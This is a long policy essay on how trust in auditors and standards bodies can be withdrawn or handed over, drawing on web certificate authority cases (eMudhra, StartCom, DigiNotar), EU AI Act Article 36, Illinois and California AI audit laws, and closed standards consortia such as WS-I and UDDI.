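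Firmaprofesional, a Spanish certificate authority, had used one root both for websites and for services such as timestamps, which Chrome's rules no longer allowed. According to its public incident report, *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), the company twice confirmed that it had read the rules and meant to comply. It also did not answer three requests from Google for comments or a progress report. After Google announced the cutoff in July, Firmaprofesional decided not to seek an exemption. By the end of August, it had moved all its new website certificates to DigiCert's platform, and 948 of its own had not yet expired. Chrome's cutoff let those remain valid until they expired. The report lists this under "where we got lucky", along with DigiCert's existing ability to issue most of the types of certificate the company needed.

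Authorities also use cutoffs for routine retirements. DigiCert told customers that Chrome would stop trusting three of its multipurpose roots on 1 July 2026 but would accept website certificates issued earlier until they expired. *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a stricter change, in which Chrome will show warnings from March 2027 on sites that depend on affected authority keys of a type called ECDSA P-256.

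### Weak keys at eMudhra

A future cutoff date doesn't help when anyone can forge certificates today. On 17 October 2026, a security researcher told browser makers that eight intermediate keys from the Indian authority eMudhra were easy to work out. India's computer emergency team said each private key was a number below 256, according to EconoTimes' *India Forms Team to Probe eMudhra's Weak Certificate Keys* (2026). An attacker could try every possibility almost instantly. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reports that the researcher signed a message with all eight keys to prove they could be worked out.

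According to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla received the report at 20:06 and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple two days later and Microsoft the day after that. Chrome blocked the keys themselves, so the block also covered any other certificate that used them. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) notes that users didn't have to update or restart their browsers.

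This step caused website owners little or no disruption. eMudhra said it had used only one of the eight intermediates and that none had issued a website certificate. The public logs also had no certificates from them, so an attacker could not have fooled a browser that requires receipts. Many other programs don't require receipts, and nobody knows whether an attacker fooled them in the nearly 18 months before the discovery.

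Protecting those programs affected genuine customers. Many of the programs use Mozilla's list of roots but not its list of blocked certificates, so on 20 October Mozilla removed the whole root above the weak keys. Jackson warned that users of software other than Firefox would lose access to some servers until the owners installed new certificates. Google also planned to remove the root, and eMudhra said this would affect one group of customers in the United States. Bugzilla's *eMudhra*, the public file on the incident, links to reports of two Indian government sites that would not load. India's technology ministry described the effects on Indian sites as very limited and brief.

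eMudhra had another root in Chrome's list with no known weak keys beneath it. Browser makers and members of the public asked the company how it generated and looked after its keys. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* says that the answers did not convincingly show that the danger stopped at the eight known keys, and it gave this root a dated cutoff. eMudhra (2026) had already announced that it was leaving the business, which brought in only about 1% of its revenue, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). It offered affected customers free replacements through partners, as EconoTimes' *eMudhra Board Decides to Exit SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Weak Keys* (2026) reports.

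### How cross-signing let a banned authority back in

In cross-signing, one authority signs another's existing key, so that browsers that trust the first also accept the second. This helps new authorities such as Let's Encrypt, which started in 2015 with a cross-signature from IdenTrust and depended on it for more than five years. But each cross-signature gives browsers another way to trust the same key, and a browser maker may not know about all of them.

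In April 2017, while still under the restrictions that followed the WoSign scandal, StartCom created a new intermediate certificate. Google's and Mozilla's date rules should have made it useless for new websites, but a few days later a French authority, Certinomis, cross-signed it. The rules applied to StartCom's and WoSign's roots but not to Certinomis's, so StartCom could issue working certificates again. About six months later, Mozilla and Google found the cross-signature and blocked it. Hiller and colleagues saw only 11 affected certificates in their data, so the practical harm was probably small, but the episode became one of the reasons browser makers distrusted Certinomis in 2019.

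DigiNotar's root also had a second route to trust, because Entrust had cross-signed it in 2007. The browser makers blocked that route too, but programs that copied their root lists without the blocks could go on accepting DigiNotar certificates until August 2013, two years after the break-in. Altogether, Hiller and colleagues found 16 cases in which cross-signing left revoked certificates valid.

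Audit bodies create the same risk when they agree to recognise each other's work. Suppose a regulator stops accepting certificates from audit body B after 1 June. Audit body A has an agreement with B, and in July it issues a certificate based entirely on B's tests, which the regulator accepts because it carries A's name. To prevent this, each certificate should state who carried out the tests and when, and a ban on B should cover B's work even when another body issues the certificate. Audit bodies should also publish their recognition agreements so that regulators know which other bodies might be relying on B's work.

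Recognition can also spread much further than anyone intended. Mozilla never accepted the US government's certificate system, but a few trusted authorities cross-signed parts of it, and those parts had cross-signed others. As a result, many programs that used Mozilla's list ended up trusting a large share of the system. If A recognises B and B recognises C, a regulator that accepts A should not have to accept C. Limits on recognition also need enforcement. The authority QuoVadis restricted a Swiss government certificate to approved domains when cross-signing it, but did not mark the restriction as mandatory, so software could ignore it.

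### Whether AI auditing could do the same

Gentle distrust depends on several things that browser makers and authorities built over years, including a public record of each authority's mistakes. Mozilla's *CA/Incident Dashboard* explains how anyone can open a compliance case, which the authority must answer with an incident report. This record let Google act against Entrust over many small failures, without waiting for a disaster. The openness is fragile, though. Bugzilla's *DigiCert* contains a complaint that legal threats can silence such discussion, and a warning that many customers might copy one who had obtained a temporary court order.

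AI auditing has no established public file for complaints about evaluators. Someone who thinks an evaluator ran a test badly can write a blog post or complain privately, but the evaluator has no general duty to answer in public. Some of the evidence may also be confidential, because evaluators often work with unreleased models on the developer's terms. A public file could still record the complaint, the answer and any correction without revealing confidential details about the model.

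Short-lived certificates limit how long a cutoff takes to finish. If an authority issues certificates at a steady rate and each lasts L days, the share of certificates valid at the cutoff that are still valid t days later is 1 − t/L. CLOSURE mentions a proposal to gradually reduce the maximum lifetime of website certificates to 47 days. The EU's AI Act allows certificates for some high-risk AI systems to last four years.

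| Certificate lasts | Still valid six months after the cutoff | All expired after |
|---|---|---|
| 47 days | None | 47 days |
| 398 days | 54% | 13 months |
| Four years | 88% | Four years |

Four years is a long time to rely on an auditor the regulator no longer trusts. Voluntary safety evaluations usually have no expiry date. Each one describes a single version of a model, and developers replace models quickly, but they can keep citing old results indefinitely. One-year certificates would help, with cheaper renewal for systems that have not changed.

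AI auditors also date their own certificates, so a distrusted auditor could backdate them, as WoSign did. This is the easiest gap to close. If auditors used independent logs like those suggested for evaluation results, a regulator could ignore any certificate without a log receipt from before the cutoff. Evaluators who publish their results immediately already have some protection, because other people's copies and news reports help establish the date.

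Spare capacity is harder to arrange for AI evaluation than for web certificates. Website owners can choose among many certificate authorities, which only have to check that the owner controls the domain. Few organisations can test the most advanced AI systems. If one of them lost its standing, the others might have no staff free, and a developer that had relied on it could use the delay as an excuse to release a model without outside tests. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring developers to keep at least two evaluators familiar with their systems.

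Somebody also has to be able to enforce the decision. Browser makers can, because a site that triggers a full-page warning loses most of its visitors. The AI Act lets national authorities restrict or withdraw an audit body's right to certify high-risk systems, and it has rules for keeping that body's existing certificates valid for up to nine months. Nobody has comparable power over voluntary evaluations, so products keep working even if a researcher says a result is worthless.

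Of these conditions, AI audit certificates under EU law therefore meet only the last one clearly, and voluntary safety evaluations don't fully meet any.

Even if AI auditing met them all, a cutoff date would be less safe there than it is for websites. Most website certificates from a careless authority are still correct, because the sites that requested them do own their domains, but a careless AI auditor may have missed a dangerous fault even in the first system it certified. A regulator should use the cutoff to stop new certificates, then have other auditors recheck the old ones, starting with the riskiest systems. Rechecking 60 certificates at three a month would take 20 months, but the auditors could finish the ten most dangerous systems within four. If the regulator has evidence of fraud, it should suspend those ten certificates until they are rechecked, much as browser makers blocked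 eMudhra's weak keys before deciding what to do about the rest.

### The objection that nobody elected the browser makers

A handful of companies decide which authorities the world's browsers accept. Google includes or removes roots in Chrome "at its sole discretion", according to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its policy requires each authority to offer Chrome's users more value than risk, and Google judges both. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it has the power to shut out competitors. On iPhones, Apple decides, and its policies prevent Chrome from using its own list. A Spanish company or an Indian ministry that disagrees with these decisions has no vote and can't appeal to an independent body.

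Browser makers face some checks. They discuss cases in public and publish their reasons, and Mozilla's decisions on Entrust and eMudhra differed from Google's in timing and method. A company can also configure its own copies of Chrome to keep trusting an authority that Google has cut off. The best argument for the present arrangement is speed. Firefox and Chrome blocked eMudhra's weak keys on the day they learned of them, while India's ministry announced its investigation four days later. A court or an international committee would probably have been slower still.

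These checks make the system tolerable for websites, where an authority that loses its place can usually send its customers elsewhere. They would be too weak for AI audits. The companies in the best position to reject an auditor's certificates, such as large cloud providers, often develop AI models themselves, and an auditor might soften its findings to stay on their lists. A public regulator is a better choice because it must follow published rules and can be challenged in court. It should be able to suspend an audit body the same day in an emergency, but be required to publish its reasons and hear an appeal within weeks.

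The regulator also needs milder penalties, because an official who can only shut an auditor down may put up with bad work for years. *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?*, by a former engineer at a certificate authority, makes this point about browser makers. The engineer had never seen them penalize an authority for revoking faulty certificates late, and argues for intermediate steps before full distrust. For an audit body, the regulator could require a second auditor to sign each new certificate, bar the body from certifying the riskiest kinds of system, or make its new certificates valid for no more than six months until its work improves.

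## Replacing an audit body and keeping its certificates valid

People can use a cutoff date to decide which of an audit body's certificates to stop accepting, but somebody still has to take responsibility for the systems the body has already certified. The EU AI Act's *Article 36* covers this for notified bodies, the organisations that national authorities approve to certify some high-risk AI systems. When a notified body can no longer do its job, its certificates can stay valid for nine months, and sometimes longer, but usually only if another notified body agrees to take them on. Illinois has passed the first American state law requiring audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models, but the law has no rules for replacing an auditor.

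### Which systems need a notified body

Many high-risk systems never go near a notified body. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows who does the checking:

| System | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Software for hiring and most other listed high-risk uses | The provider, meaning the company that puts it on the market |
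| Biometric systems, such as some facial recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied official standards; otherwise a notified body |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities | A public authority, wherever the rules call for a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, which may be a notified body |

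If neither official standards nor the Commission's substitute for them is ready in time, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need certification from a notified body, which will add to those bodies' work. Their certificates last up to four years for biometric systems and five for AI in regulated products, so a body that fails could leave behind several years' worth of certificates that are still valid.

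Article 36 has applied since August 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change Article 36 but postponed the duties that make certificates necessary. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 36 has therefore had few, if any, certificates to protect so far, and nobody knows how well it will work.

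### When a notified body closes by choice

A notified body that plans to close must tell its national authority and the affected providers at least a year ahead. Its certificates can stay valid for nine months after it stops work, but only if another notified body has confirmed in writing that it will take responsibility for the systems they cover. The new body must fully assess each system within those nine months before issuing its own certificate.

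Suppose a body announces on 1 March 2029 that it will close on 1 March 2030. A provider with a certificate valid until 2032 has a year to find another body. If it finds one, the old certificate remains valid until 1 December 2030, and the new body has to finish its assessment by then. Otherwise, the certificate stops being valid on the day the old body closes, two years early.

The one-year notice requirement applies only to planned closures. A body that runs out of money has to tell people "as soon as possible", which might be as late as the week it stops paying its staff.

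### When the authority steps in

If a national authority has good reason to think that a notified body no longer meets the requirements, it must investigate and hear the body's side. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's approval, depending on how serious the failure is. The body has ten days to tell the providers. The authority must also work out which certificates the body should never have issued and make the body suspend or withdraw them. The protections below don't apply to those certificates.

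During a suspension or restriction, the other certificates can stay valid in two ways. The authority can confirm within a month that the affected certificates pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and set a timetable for fixing the problem. Or it can confirm that the body will issue, amend and reissue no relevant certificates in the meantime, and state whether the body can still look after the existing ones. If it can't, each provider has three months to show that another notified body is temporarily doing so.

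Withdrawal is harder on providers, because they must meet two conditions to get the nine months. The authority in the provider's own country has to confirm that the system poses no risk, and another notified body has to accept immediate responsibility in writing and finish its assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. If the authority withdraws a body's approval on 1 March 2030, the dates are:

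| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2030 | The authority withdraws approval and informs the Commission and the other EU countries |
| 11 March 2030 | Last day for the body to tell its providers |
| 1 June 2030 | The authority's report on the affected certificates is due |
| 1 December 2030 | Certificates that met both conditions end, unless the provider's national authority extends them |
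| 1 March 2031 | A first three-month extension ends, and the new body's assessments are due |
| 1 December 2031 | Latest possible end, on a generous reading of the rule |

The last row depends on an ambiguous phrase. National authorities may extend certificates by three months at a time, up to a limit of "12 months in total". If the limit applies only to the extensions, a certificate could last 21 months after the withdrawal. If it includes the original nine months, only one extension is possible. The second reading fits the 12-month deadline for assessments, and a provider would be wise to plan for it.

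Without an extension, the certificate runs out three months before the 12-month deadline for the new assessment. The Article also sets no deadline for either confirmation after a withdrawal and leaves the certificate's status unclear while the provider waits for them. If the body had customers in ten countries, the authority in each one would have to decide separately.

An authority that took "no risk" literally could hardly ever confirm it, particularly for systems whose only outside examiner has just lost its approval. In practice, authorities will probably take it to mean that nobody has found a serious problem, which is a much weaker assurance.

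A planned closure needs no such confirmation, so a body under investigation has a reason to announce that it is closing so that its customers avoid the check. The authority can still withdraw the body's approval before the closing date, and should if it suspects the certificates are unsound.

### What the new body receives

After restricting, suspending or withdrawing an audit body's approval, the national authority must ensure that the body's files are kept, and must share them on request with its counterparts in other EU countries and with the authorities that police products on the market. The same duty applies to planned closures, because the authority withdraws the approval of a body that has ceased work. The Article gives the new notified body no right to see the files.

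The new body can also learn from information that notified bodies share. They have to tell one another about certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn, and to share relevant information about negative results with bodies that assess the same kinds of system. They share positive results only on request. So the new body might learn that a system once failed a test, but not about suspicions the old body never followed up.

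The old body's records matter a good deal in the first months, when the new body is responsible for systems it hasn't yet examined, but less for the final certificate, which requires a full assessment anyway. Providers can prepare by keeping every question, test report and letter from their notified body, and by getting its permission in advance to pass them on. The old body's internal notes are harder to obtain, because its staff have a duty of professional secrecy. A clause in the original contract could allow the body to release them to a specified kind of successor.

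### Finding a body that will say yes

Article 36 does not oblige any notified body to take on another's customers. If none agrees, those customers lose the protection that applies after a planned closure or a withdrawal, even if their systems are safe.

A notified body has reasons to refuse to take over another body's certificates. It needs specialists who understand the type of system, and they may have no time. It also needs liability insurance for its assessments, and the insurer may object to certificates that another body issued. If it breaches its main duties, it can be fined up to €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. A careful body would probably protect itself by accepting the well-documented systems and turning away the doubtful ones, which would leave the authority with systems that nobody wants to examine.

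Even bodies willing to take over may be too busy. In October 2025 Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned the European Commission that a shortage of notified bodies would jeopardise enforcement of the AI Act, "massively hinder" its application and delay new products. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reports that the association also worried about the cost of employing specialists and wanted officials to consider compensating its members. Team-NB was lobbying for its members, so its warning calls for some caution. But the Commission had also heard in its consultations about delays in approving these bodies, and the 2026 amendment gives slow progress on national assessment arrangements as one reason for the extra burden on companies.

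The amendment adopts part of what Team-NB asked for. Bodies that already certify products such as medical devices can also assess the AI in them, if the authorities have checked their independence and competence. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act itself. Bodies seeking approval under both laws can make a single application where the product law provides for one. This should put more bodies on the list before August 2028. It doesn't provide any more trained assessors, and the existing ones will still have their medical-device work.

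Suppose a body with 120 certificates disappears, and three others can each fit in four extra assessments a month. At one assessment per certificate, they would need ten months to reassess them all.

| Situation | Months available | Assessments finished | Certificates left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden withdrawal, work starts at once | 9 | 108 | 12 |
| Sudden withdrawal, contracts take three months | 6 | 72 | 48 |
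| The same, with one three-month extension | 9 | 108 | 12 |
| Planned closure, work starts on the day of the announcement | 21 | 120 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a year's warning helps more than an extra three months at the end. When an audit body fails suddenly, national authorities could get some of the same benefit if they had asked each provider, when it first got a certificate, to name a second body that had agreed in principle to step in. The second body would charge for this. Its promise would be worth little if it had made the same one to 100 other providers, so authorities should count how many promises each body has made.

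A public assessor of last resort would be more reliable. The AI Act already makes public authorities the notified body for some police and immigration systems, and the amendment makes the Commission responsible for pre-market assessments of certain systems that its AI Office supervises. Extending this to systems whose notified body no longer operates would require a change in the law and enough qualified civil servants, who are also in short supply.

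### Who audits frontier developers in late 2026

European notified bodies certify particular high-risk systems, while frontier AI auditors examine frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines this work as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to information that isn't public.

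Few organisations do anything close to this, and those that do work mostly by agreement with the developers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a research meeting held in May, describes independent auditing as only beginning to emerge, through collaborations between developers, outside evaluators and government agencies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR, one of the outside evaluators, investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face using about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. If METR had closed halfway through, a successor would have needed OpenAI's agreement to continue and, quite possibly, another few hundred thousand dollars' worth of access.

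The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that is trying to work out how to make auditing effective and universal, according to Miles Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it publicly in January 2026, arguing that AI companies should not assess their own work (Fortune, 2026). AVERI may influence how other organisations audit, but a developer whose auditor had just closed could not assume that AVERI would take over.

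*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed the country's first legal requirement for independent AI audits on 6 July 2026. The first audits are not due until 2028. California and New York, which also have laws on frontier models, had required only disclosure, according to Cooley (2026).

California has since gone further. Its governor signed one bill on how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. According to CalMatters' summary of the first bill, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to take steps towards choosing and regulating the verifiers, so the state is unlikely to have designated any by December 2026.

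Congress is considering similar ideas, while Virginia has only ordered a study. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal law that would require large developers to hire federally licensed verifiers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines a class of licensed verification organisations.

### What a replacement auditor would inherit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. From January 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has met the Act's requirements on its safety framework and public reports. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the audit's result.

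Access rights would pass to a new auditor fairly easily. The Act gives the developer's auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, so a replacement has the same right as its predecessor from the day it is hired. The developer still decides when to hire the replacement and how long the security checks take.

Working papers are the biggest gap. To protect its secrets or public safety, a developer may bar the auditor from taking notes or from copying, keeping or removing documents, and may require it to read everything on the company's premises. These restrictions are understandable when the documents describe how to steal a model or get round its safeguards. But an auditor that closes in the middle of an audit may leave no working papers for its replacement. The Act exempts auditors' working papers held by the state from public records requests, but it doesn't require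 anyone to send them to the state.

Open findings are somewhat better protected. The auditor must report any material departures from the rules, recommend improvements, and explain its methods and what information it reviewed. The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as a model is deployed and for five years after that. It must also publish a redacted version. The Act entitles auditors to unredacted copies of anything the developer publishes under it, so the next auditor should be able to read the previous year's full report. However, nobody has to check whether the developer followed the recommendations, and any concerns the old auditor had not yet written up would be lost.

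The Act also has no procedure for changing auditors. Suppose a developer's auditor shuts down in October 2028, before finishing its report. The developer gets no extra time, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to have an audit done. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, so a court might well be lenient. A developer that hurriedly hired the only firm available would avoid the penalty, but the audit might be much worse.

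Suppose instead that the auditor hasn't failed, but the developer dismisses it in October because its draft report is critical. The developer doesn't have to tell the state that it has changed auditors or explain why, and a confidentiality agreement could keep the old auditor quiet. To outsiders, the dismissal would look the same as a failure. This gap is more worrying than the missing papers because it lets a developer disguise the removal of a critical auditor.

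Illinois has one advantage over the European rules. Each report covers a single year, so if an auditor turns out to be incompetent, another should examine the developer within about 12 months. A bad European certificate could last five years if nobody noticed. But Illinois doesn't license its auditors, so if one proves dishonest, the state has no approval to withdraw and no procedure for reviewing that auditor's earlier reports.

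### Terms that would make a handover possible

For voluntary evaluations, a handover depends on whatever the evaluator and developer agreed. Audits under the Illinois law also depend heavily on the contract, because the Act says so little on the subject. These terms would fill most of the gaps:

| What has to pass on | Term to put in the contract |
|---|---|
| Working papers | The auditor keeps a sealed set in a secure room and gives an outside custodian a digest of each file |
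| Access | A reserve auditor passes the developer's security checks in advance |
| Open findings | The auditor keeps a numbered list, including unproven concerns, and sends it to its successor when it leaves |
| Reasons for leaving | Either side may explain the change to the regulator, whatever the confidentiality terms |
| Money and computing | The developer pays fees in advance and sets aside enough model access to finish the audit |

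The secure room would usually belong to the developer, which is uncomfortable because the company would be storing the evidence against itself. The digests would reveal an altered or missing file but could not restore it. Papers that can leave the building would be safer in a restricted archive run by someone else. The developer may insist on keeping other material, such as instructions for defeating a model's safeguards, on its own premises.

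A reserve auditor would also be expensive, and because so few firms are qualified, it might already be working for a competitor. Developers could reduce the cost by having the reserve review one small part of each year's audit. The reserve would then know the systems and staff before an emergency, and its results would provide some check on the main auditor.

California is in the best position to make such terms compulsory, because its agency has not yet settled the rules for verifiers and must consult working groups on standards and procedures. It could require a year's notice of a planned closure, as the EU does, and immediate notice whenever a developer changes verifiers. It should also give the successor a right to the files, which Article 36 does not provide.

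## Moving a standard when its organisation dissolves

Standards bodies are starting to supply audit criteria and incident definitions for AI. Like auditors, they can close, and the work that kept their standards usable may then stop. Three cases from web technology had very different results, depending mostly on which parts of that work others took over.

### What a standard needs after publication

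Suppose a standard for incident reports asks for "the date of the incident". A hospital wants to know whether this means the day a patient came to harm or the day staff found out. Somebody has to answer, and other hospitals have to hear the answer, or they will fill in the same field differently. A published standard creates several jobs like this:

| Job | What happens if nobody does it |
|---|---|
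| Answering questions of interpretation | Users decide for themselves, and their versions drift apart |
| Running conformity tests | Buyers can't tell whether a product follows the standard |
| Keeping lists of codes | New items get no code, or two items get the same one |
| Correcting errors | Known faults stay in the official text |
| Holding copyright and patent promises | Nothing, until someone wants to change the text or sells a patent |

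The first three depend on staff or running computers, so they can fail on the day the organisation closes. Errors build up more slowly. Problems with copyright and patents may stay hidden for years, and by then the people who could have signed the papers may be hard to find.

### The Web Services Interoperability Organization

The Web Services Interoperability Organization (WS-I) helped different companies' software exchange data over the internet. It wrote profiles, which explain how to use a group of existing standards together, and supplied sample programs and testing tools. In July 2010, after eight years, it announced that it would move to OASIS, a nonprofit consortium that already maintained several of those standards. According to OASIS (2010), the transfer covered the profiles' ownership and maintenance, the testing and the website's content. OASIS would also maintain the profiles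 that ISO had adopted as international standards.

Former WS-I board members were to fill eight of the nine seats on the new OASIS steering committee. Even so, the committee that would maintain the profiles did not start work until two years after the announcement, in July 2012 according to its OASIS closure notice.

Each correction required work from several people. Users reported faults to a public mailing list. One committee member logged each report and replied, another investigated and recommended an answer, and the committee decided at its next meeting. The committee also turned four profiles into OASIS specifications, with clearer rules on what a product must do to conform. In December 2017, OASIS ended the wider WS-I section, promised public access to the archives "in perpetuity" and left the committee in charge of maintenance (OASIS, 2017).

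OASIS also closed the committee on 4 October 2022. The address for comments stayed open, but there was no longer a committee to rule on them. ISO nevertheless reviewed the profile on attachments in 2024 and confirmed it as current. It confirmed the other two, the Basic Profile and the SOAP binding profile, on 12 September that year. ISO could still revise them through its own procedures, but the specialists it had relied on no longer meet.

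Other standards still refer to the profiles. A reference list at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites several by their old ws-i.org addresses, so somebody has to keep renewing that domain. The old WS-I home page still has a notice that the OASIS section "continues the WS-I mission", although that section closed in 2017.

### The Liberty Alliance

The Liberty Alliance was a group of companies working on digital identity, including ways to use one login for several services. *The Kantara Initiative for Online Identity* (Maler and Adams, 2010) says that in 2008 Liberty's board saw the need for a broader organisation. The Internet Society joined the board early in 2009, mainly because of the planned change, according to one of its representatives on an IETF mailing list. The new organisation launched in April 2009 as the Kantara Initiative, with Liberty among its founders.

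Liberty's testing programme moved successfully. The *Kantara Newsletter* (Kantara Initiative, 2009) reports that more vendors than ever took part in that summer's tests, which Kantara planned to expand. By April 2010, Kantara had its own programme, with a working group to help when participants interpreted a protocol differently (Kantara Initiative, 2010). In May, Kantara approved version 2.0 of a framework for assessing organisations that issue login credentials. Work on the framework had begun at the Electronic Authentication Partnership and continued at Liberty, so people were still improving it after it had moved between organisations twice.

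Technical specifications could not stay at Kantara in the same way. Kantara says in its FAQ that it is not a standards body for technical specifications, and that its groups must submit any they write to an organisation that is. The 2009 tests covered SAML 2.0, a login standard that OASIS maintains. If testers found a fault in the standard itself, they had to ask OASIS to fix it. This division of work can work well, but only while both organisations have people to do their share.

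Liberty's handover probably went better than most because it began while the old organisation was still active and customers wanted the tests. But almost all the evidence comes from Kantara and its leaders, and it covers only about the first year.

### The UDDI registry

UDDI (Universal Description, Discovery and Integration) is a specification for directories of the online services that companies' computers offer. IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran a public one, the UDDI Business Registry, and copied entries between their sites. OASIS took over the specification in 2002, but the three companies kept running the registry. In mid-December 2005 they announced it would close on 12 January 2006.

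OASIS's *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition* reports the companies' explanation that the registry had proved the specification worked by running for five years and managing over 50,000 entries. In Microsoft's *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005), a Microsoft blogger called it a "tragedy of the commons type of story", since anyone could publish an entry and, without direct funding, nobody checked the quality. Both accounts can be true, because a registry can prove that a specification works and still be full of poor entries.

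Users had about four weeks to retrieve public entries. The terms of use let them keep and use their copies, but the companies did not name anyone to continue the service. Some software queried the registry automatically. For example, a document-protection feature in Windows Server 2003 used it to find the addresses of Microsoft services.

The closure also damaged the specification. Every UDDI entry has a key, and two directories can share entries safely only if they never give the same key to different things. The specification recommended the public registry as the "root" to prevent such clashes, and advised against setting up alternatives. On the OASIS mailing list, a committee member objected that the closure undermined sharing between companies and would force a rewrite of that part of the specification.

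Later users worked around the problem. An OASIS technical note dated August 2006 describes keys that include their owner's domain name, such as uddi:gs1.org:gln. IBM's *UDDI registry Version 3 entity keys* explains how a company can make its own directory a root, which works inside that company but does not restore a shared directory for everyone.

The committee that maintained the specification lasted less than two years after the registry closed. It chose to go dormant in November 2006. OASIS may review any committee that has not met for six months, and its staff asked about this one the following July. OASIS's *UDDI TC* (2007) shows that the co-chair twice postponed a meeting to close the committee, from 7 August to 28 August and then to 18 September, because too few members had replied or could attend.

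In *Closure of OASIS UDDI Specification TC*, Clark, OASIS's director of standards development, confirmed that the committee's members had voted to close it in late 2007, and described the standards as "in wide use". InfoQ (2008) was sceptical, reporting that demand for registries had grown but adoption of UDDI had not. Clark directed users to a community website. That site, which hosts *OASIS UDDI Specification Technical Committee* (carolgeyer, 2006), no longer accepts posts.

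### How long standards consortia last

WS-I and the Liberty Alliance were consortia, which are alliances of companies and others that write standards outside formal bodies such as ISO. There is little research on how long consortia last. *Attributes and Dynamic Development Phases of Informal ICT Standards Consortia* (Pohlmann, 2010) followed 435 of them through 15 editions of a European survey between 1998 and 2009. Between May 2001 and October 2002, 107 ended. Another 50 closed or merged in the year to September 2007, about one in six of the 304 that existed at the 2006 peak.

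Pohlmann links both waves to economic downturns. The link is plausible for the first wave, which followed the dot-com crash, but weaker for the second, which came a year before the worst of the financial crisis. An earlier comparison by Blind and Gauch also found a significant fall in the number of consortia between 2000 and 2004. Companies and other commercial organisations made up about 94% of the members in Pohlmann's data. About 84% of the consortia had a narrow purpose, so they would have little else to do if their members lost interest in their one standard.

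Two later studies looked at which consortia survive. *The Evolution of ICT Standards Consortia* (Pohlmann, 2014) found that survival depended especially on how members coordinated their work and on the consortium's scope. *Exploring standards consortium survival in high tech industries* (Kamps, de Vries and van de Kaa, 2017) found that consortia lasted longer if new strategic members kept joining. This may partly be because companies prefer to join consortia that are already doing well.

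Pohlmann's counts track organisations rather than their standards. By that measure WS-I ended around 2010, although a committee could correct its profiles until 2022. An institution that relies on a standard needs to know how long the standard can be corrected, which these counts don't show.

### Transferring copyright and patent promises

A standards body that owns the copyright in a standard can assign it in writing to a successor, which can then correct the text and publish new versions. A licence to read and copy the standard usually doesn't allow this. If the contributors kept their copyright, the body can pass on only the permissions they gave it. The copyright notice in OASIS's *UDDI Version 3.0.2* (2004) names the founding companies as well as OASIS, so anyone wanting to revise the text independently would first have to work out whose permission they needed. If a body dissolves without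 assigning its copyright, it may take a lawyer to establish who owns it now.

Patents are harder to transfer because they belong to the members. The body holds only the members' promises to license them to people who use the standard. Pohlmann could classify the patent rules of just 95 consortia, partly because many consortia's rules were unclear. Of those 95, about 55% asked for licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which can include a fee, and about 43% required free licences.

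Suppose a company promises a consortium that anyone may use its patented method free of charge when following version 1.0 of an incident-reporting standard. If the consortium dissolves and the company sells the patent, the promise's wording and national law determine whether the buyer has to keep it. The promise is safer if the company makes it directly to everyone who uses the standard, cannot withdraw it, and must bind any buyer to the same terms. It should also cover corrected versions. Otherwise the consortium's successor could fix a spelling mistake in version 1.0, but adding a feature in version 1.1 might expose users to a claim of patent infringement.

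At Kantara, each working group chose its patent and copyright rules at the start to suit the standards body that would eventually receive its specification, and participants had to accept the rules before joining. Getting their agreement is much easier then than after the organisation closes, when former members have no reason to reply.

An institution can prepare for the remaining jobs by naming a maintenance agency to handle corrections and code lists, and a default recipient to take over if the agency closes. The UDDI case suggests also checking whether the agency is still active. If the agency leaves a reported fault undecided for six months, the default recipient could ask for an explanation, and after 12 months it could take over.

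### The Global Partnership on AI joins the OECD

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is a group of governments that work together on AI policy with outside experts. The OECD hosted its secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France. GPAI (2024) explains that members negotiated a new agreement because this one was due to end in December 2023. The talks ended in a merger, which OECD (2024) announced at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024. The merged partnership initially had 44 member countries.

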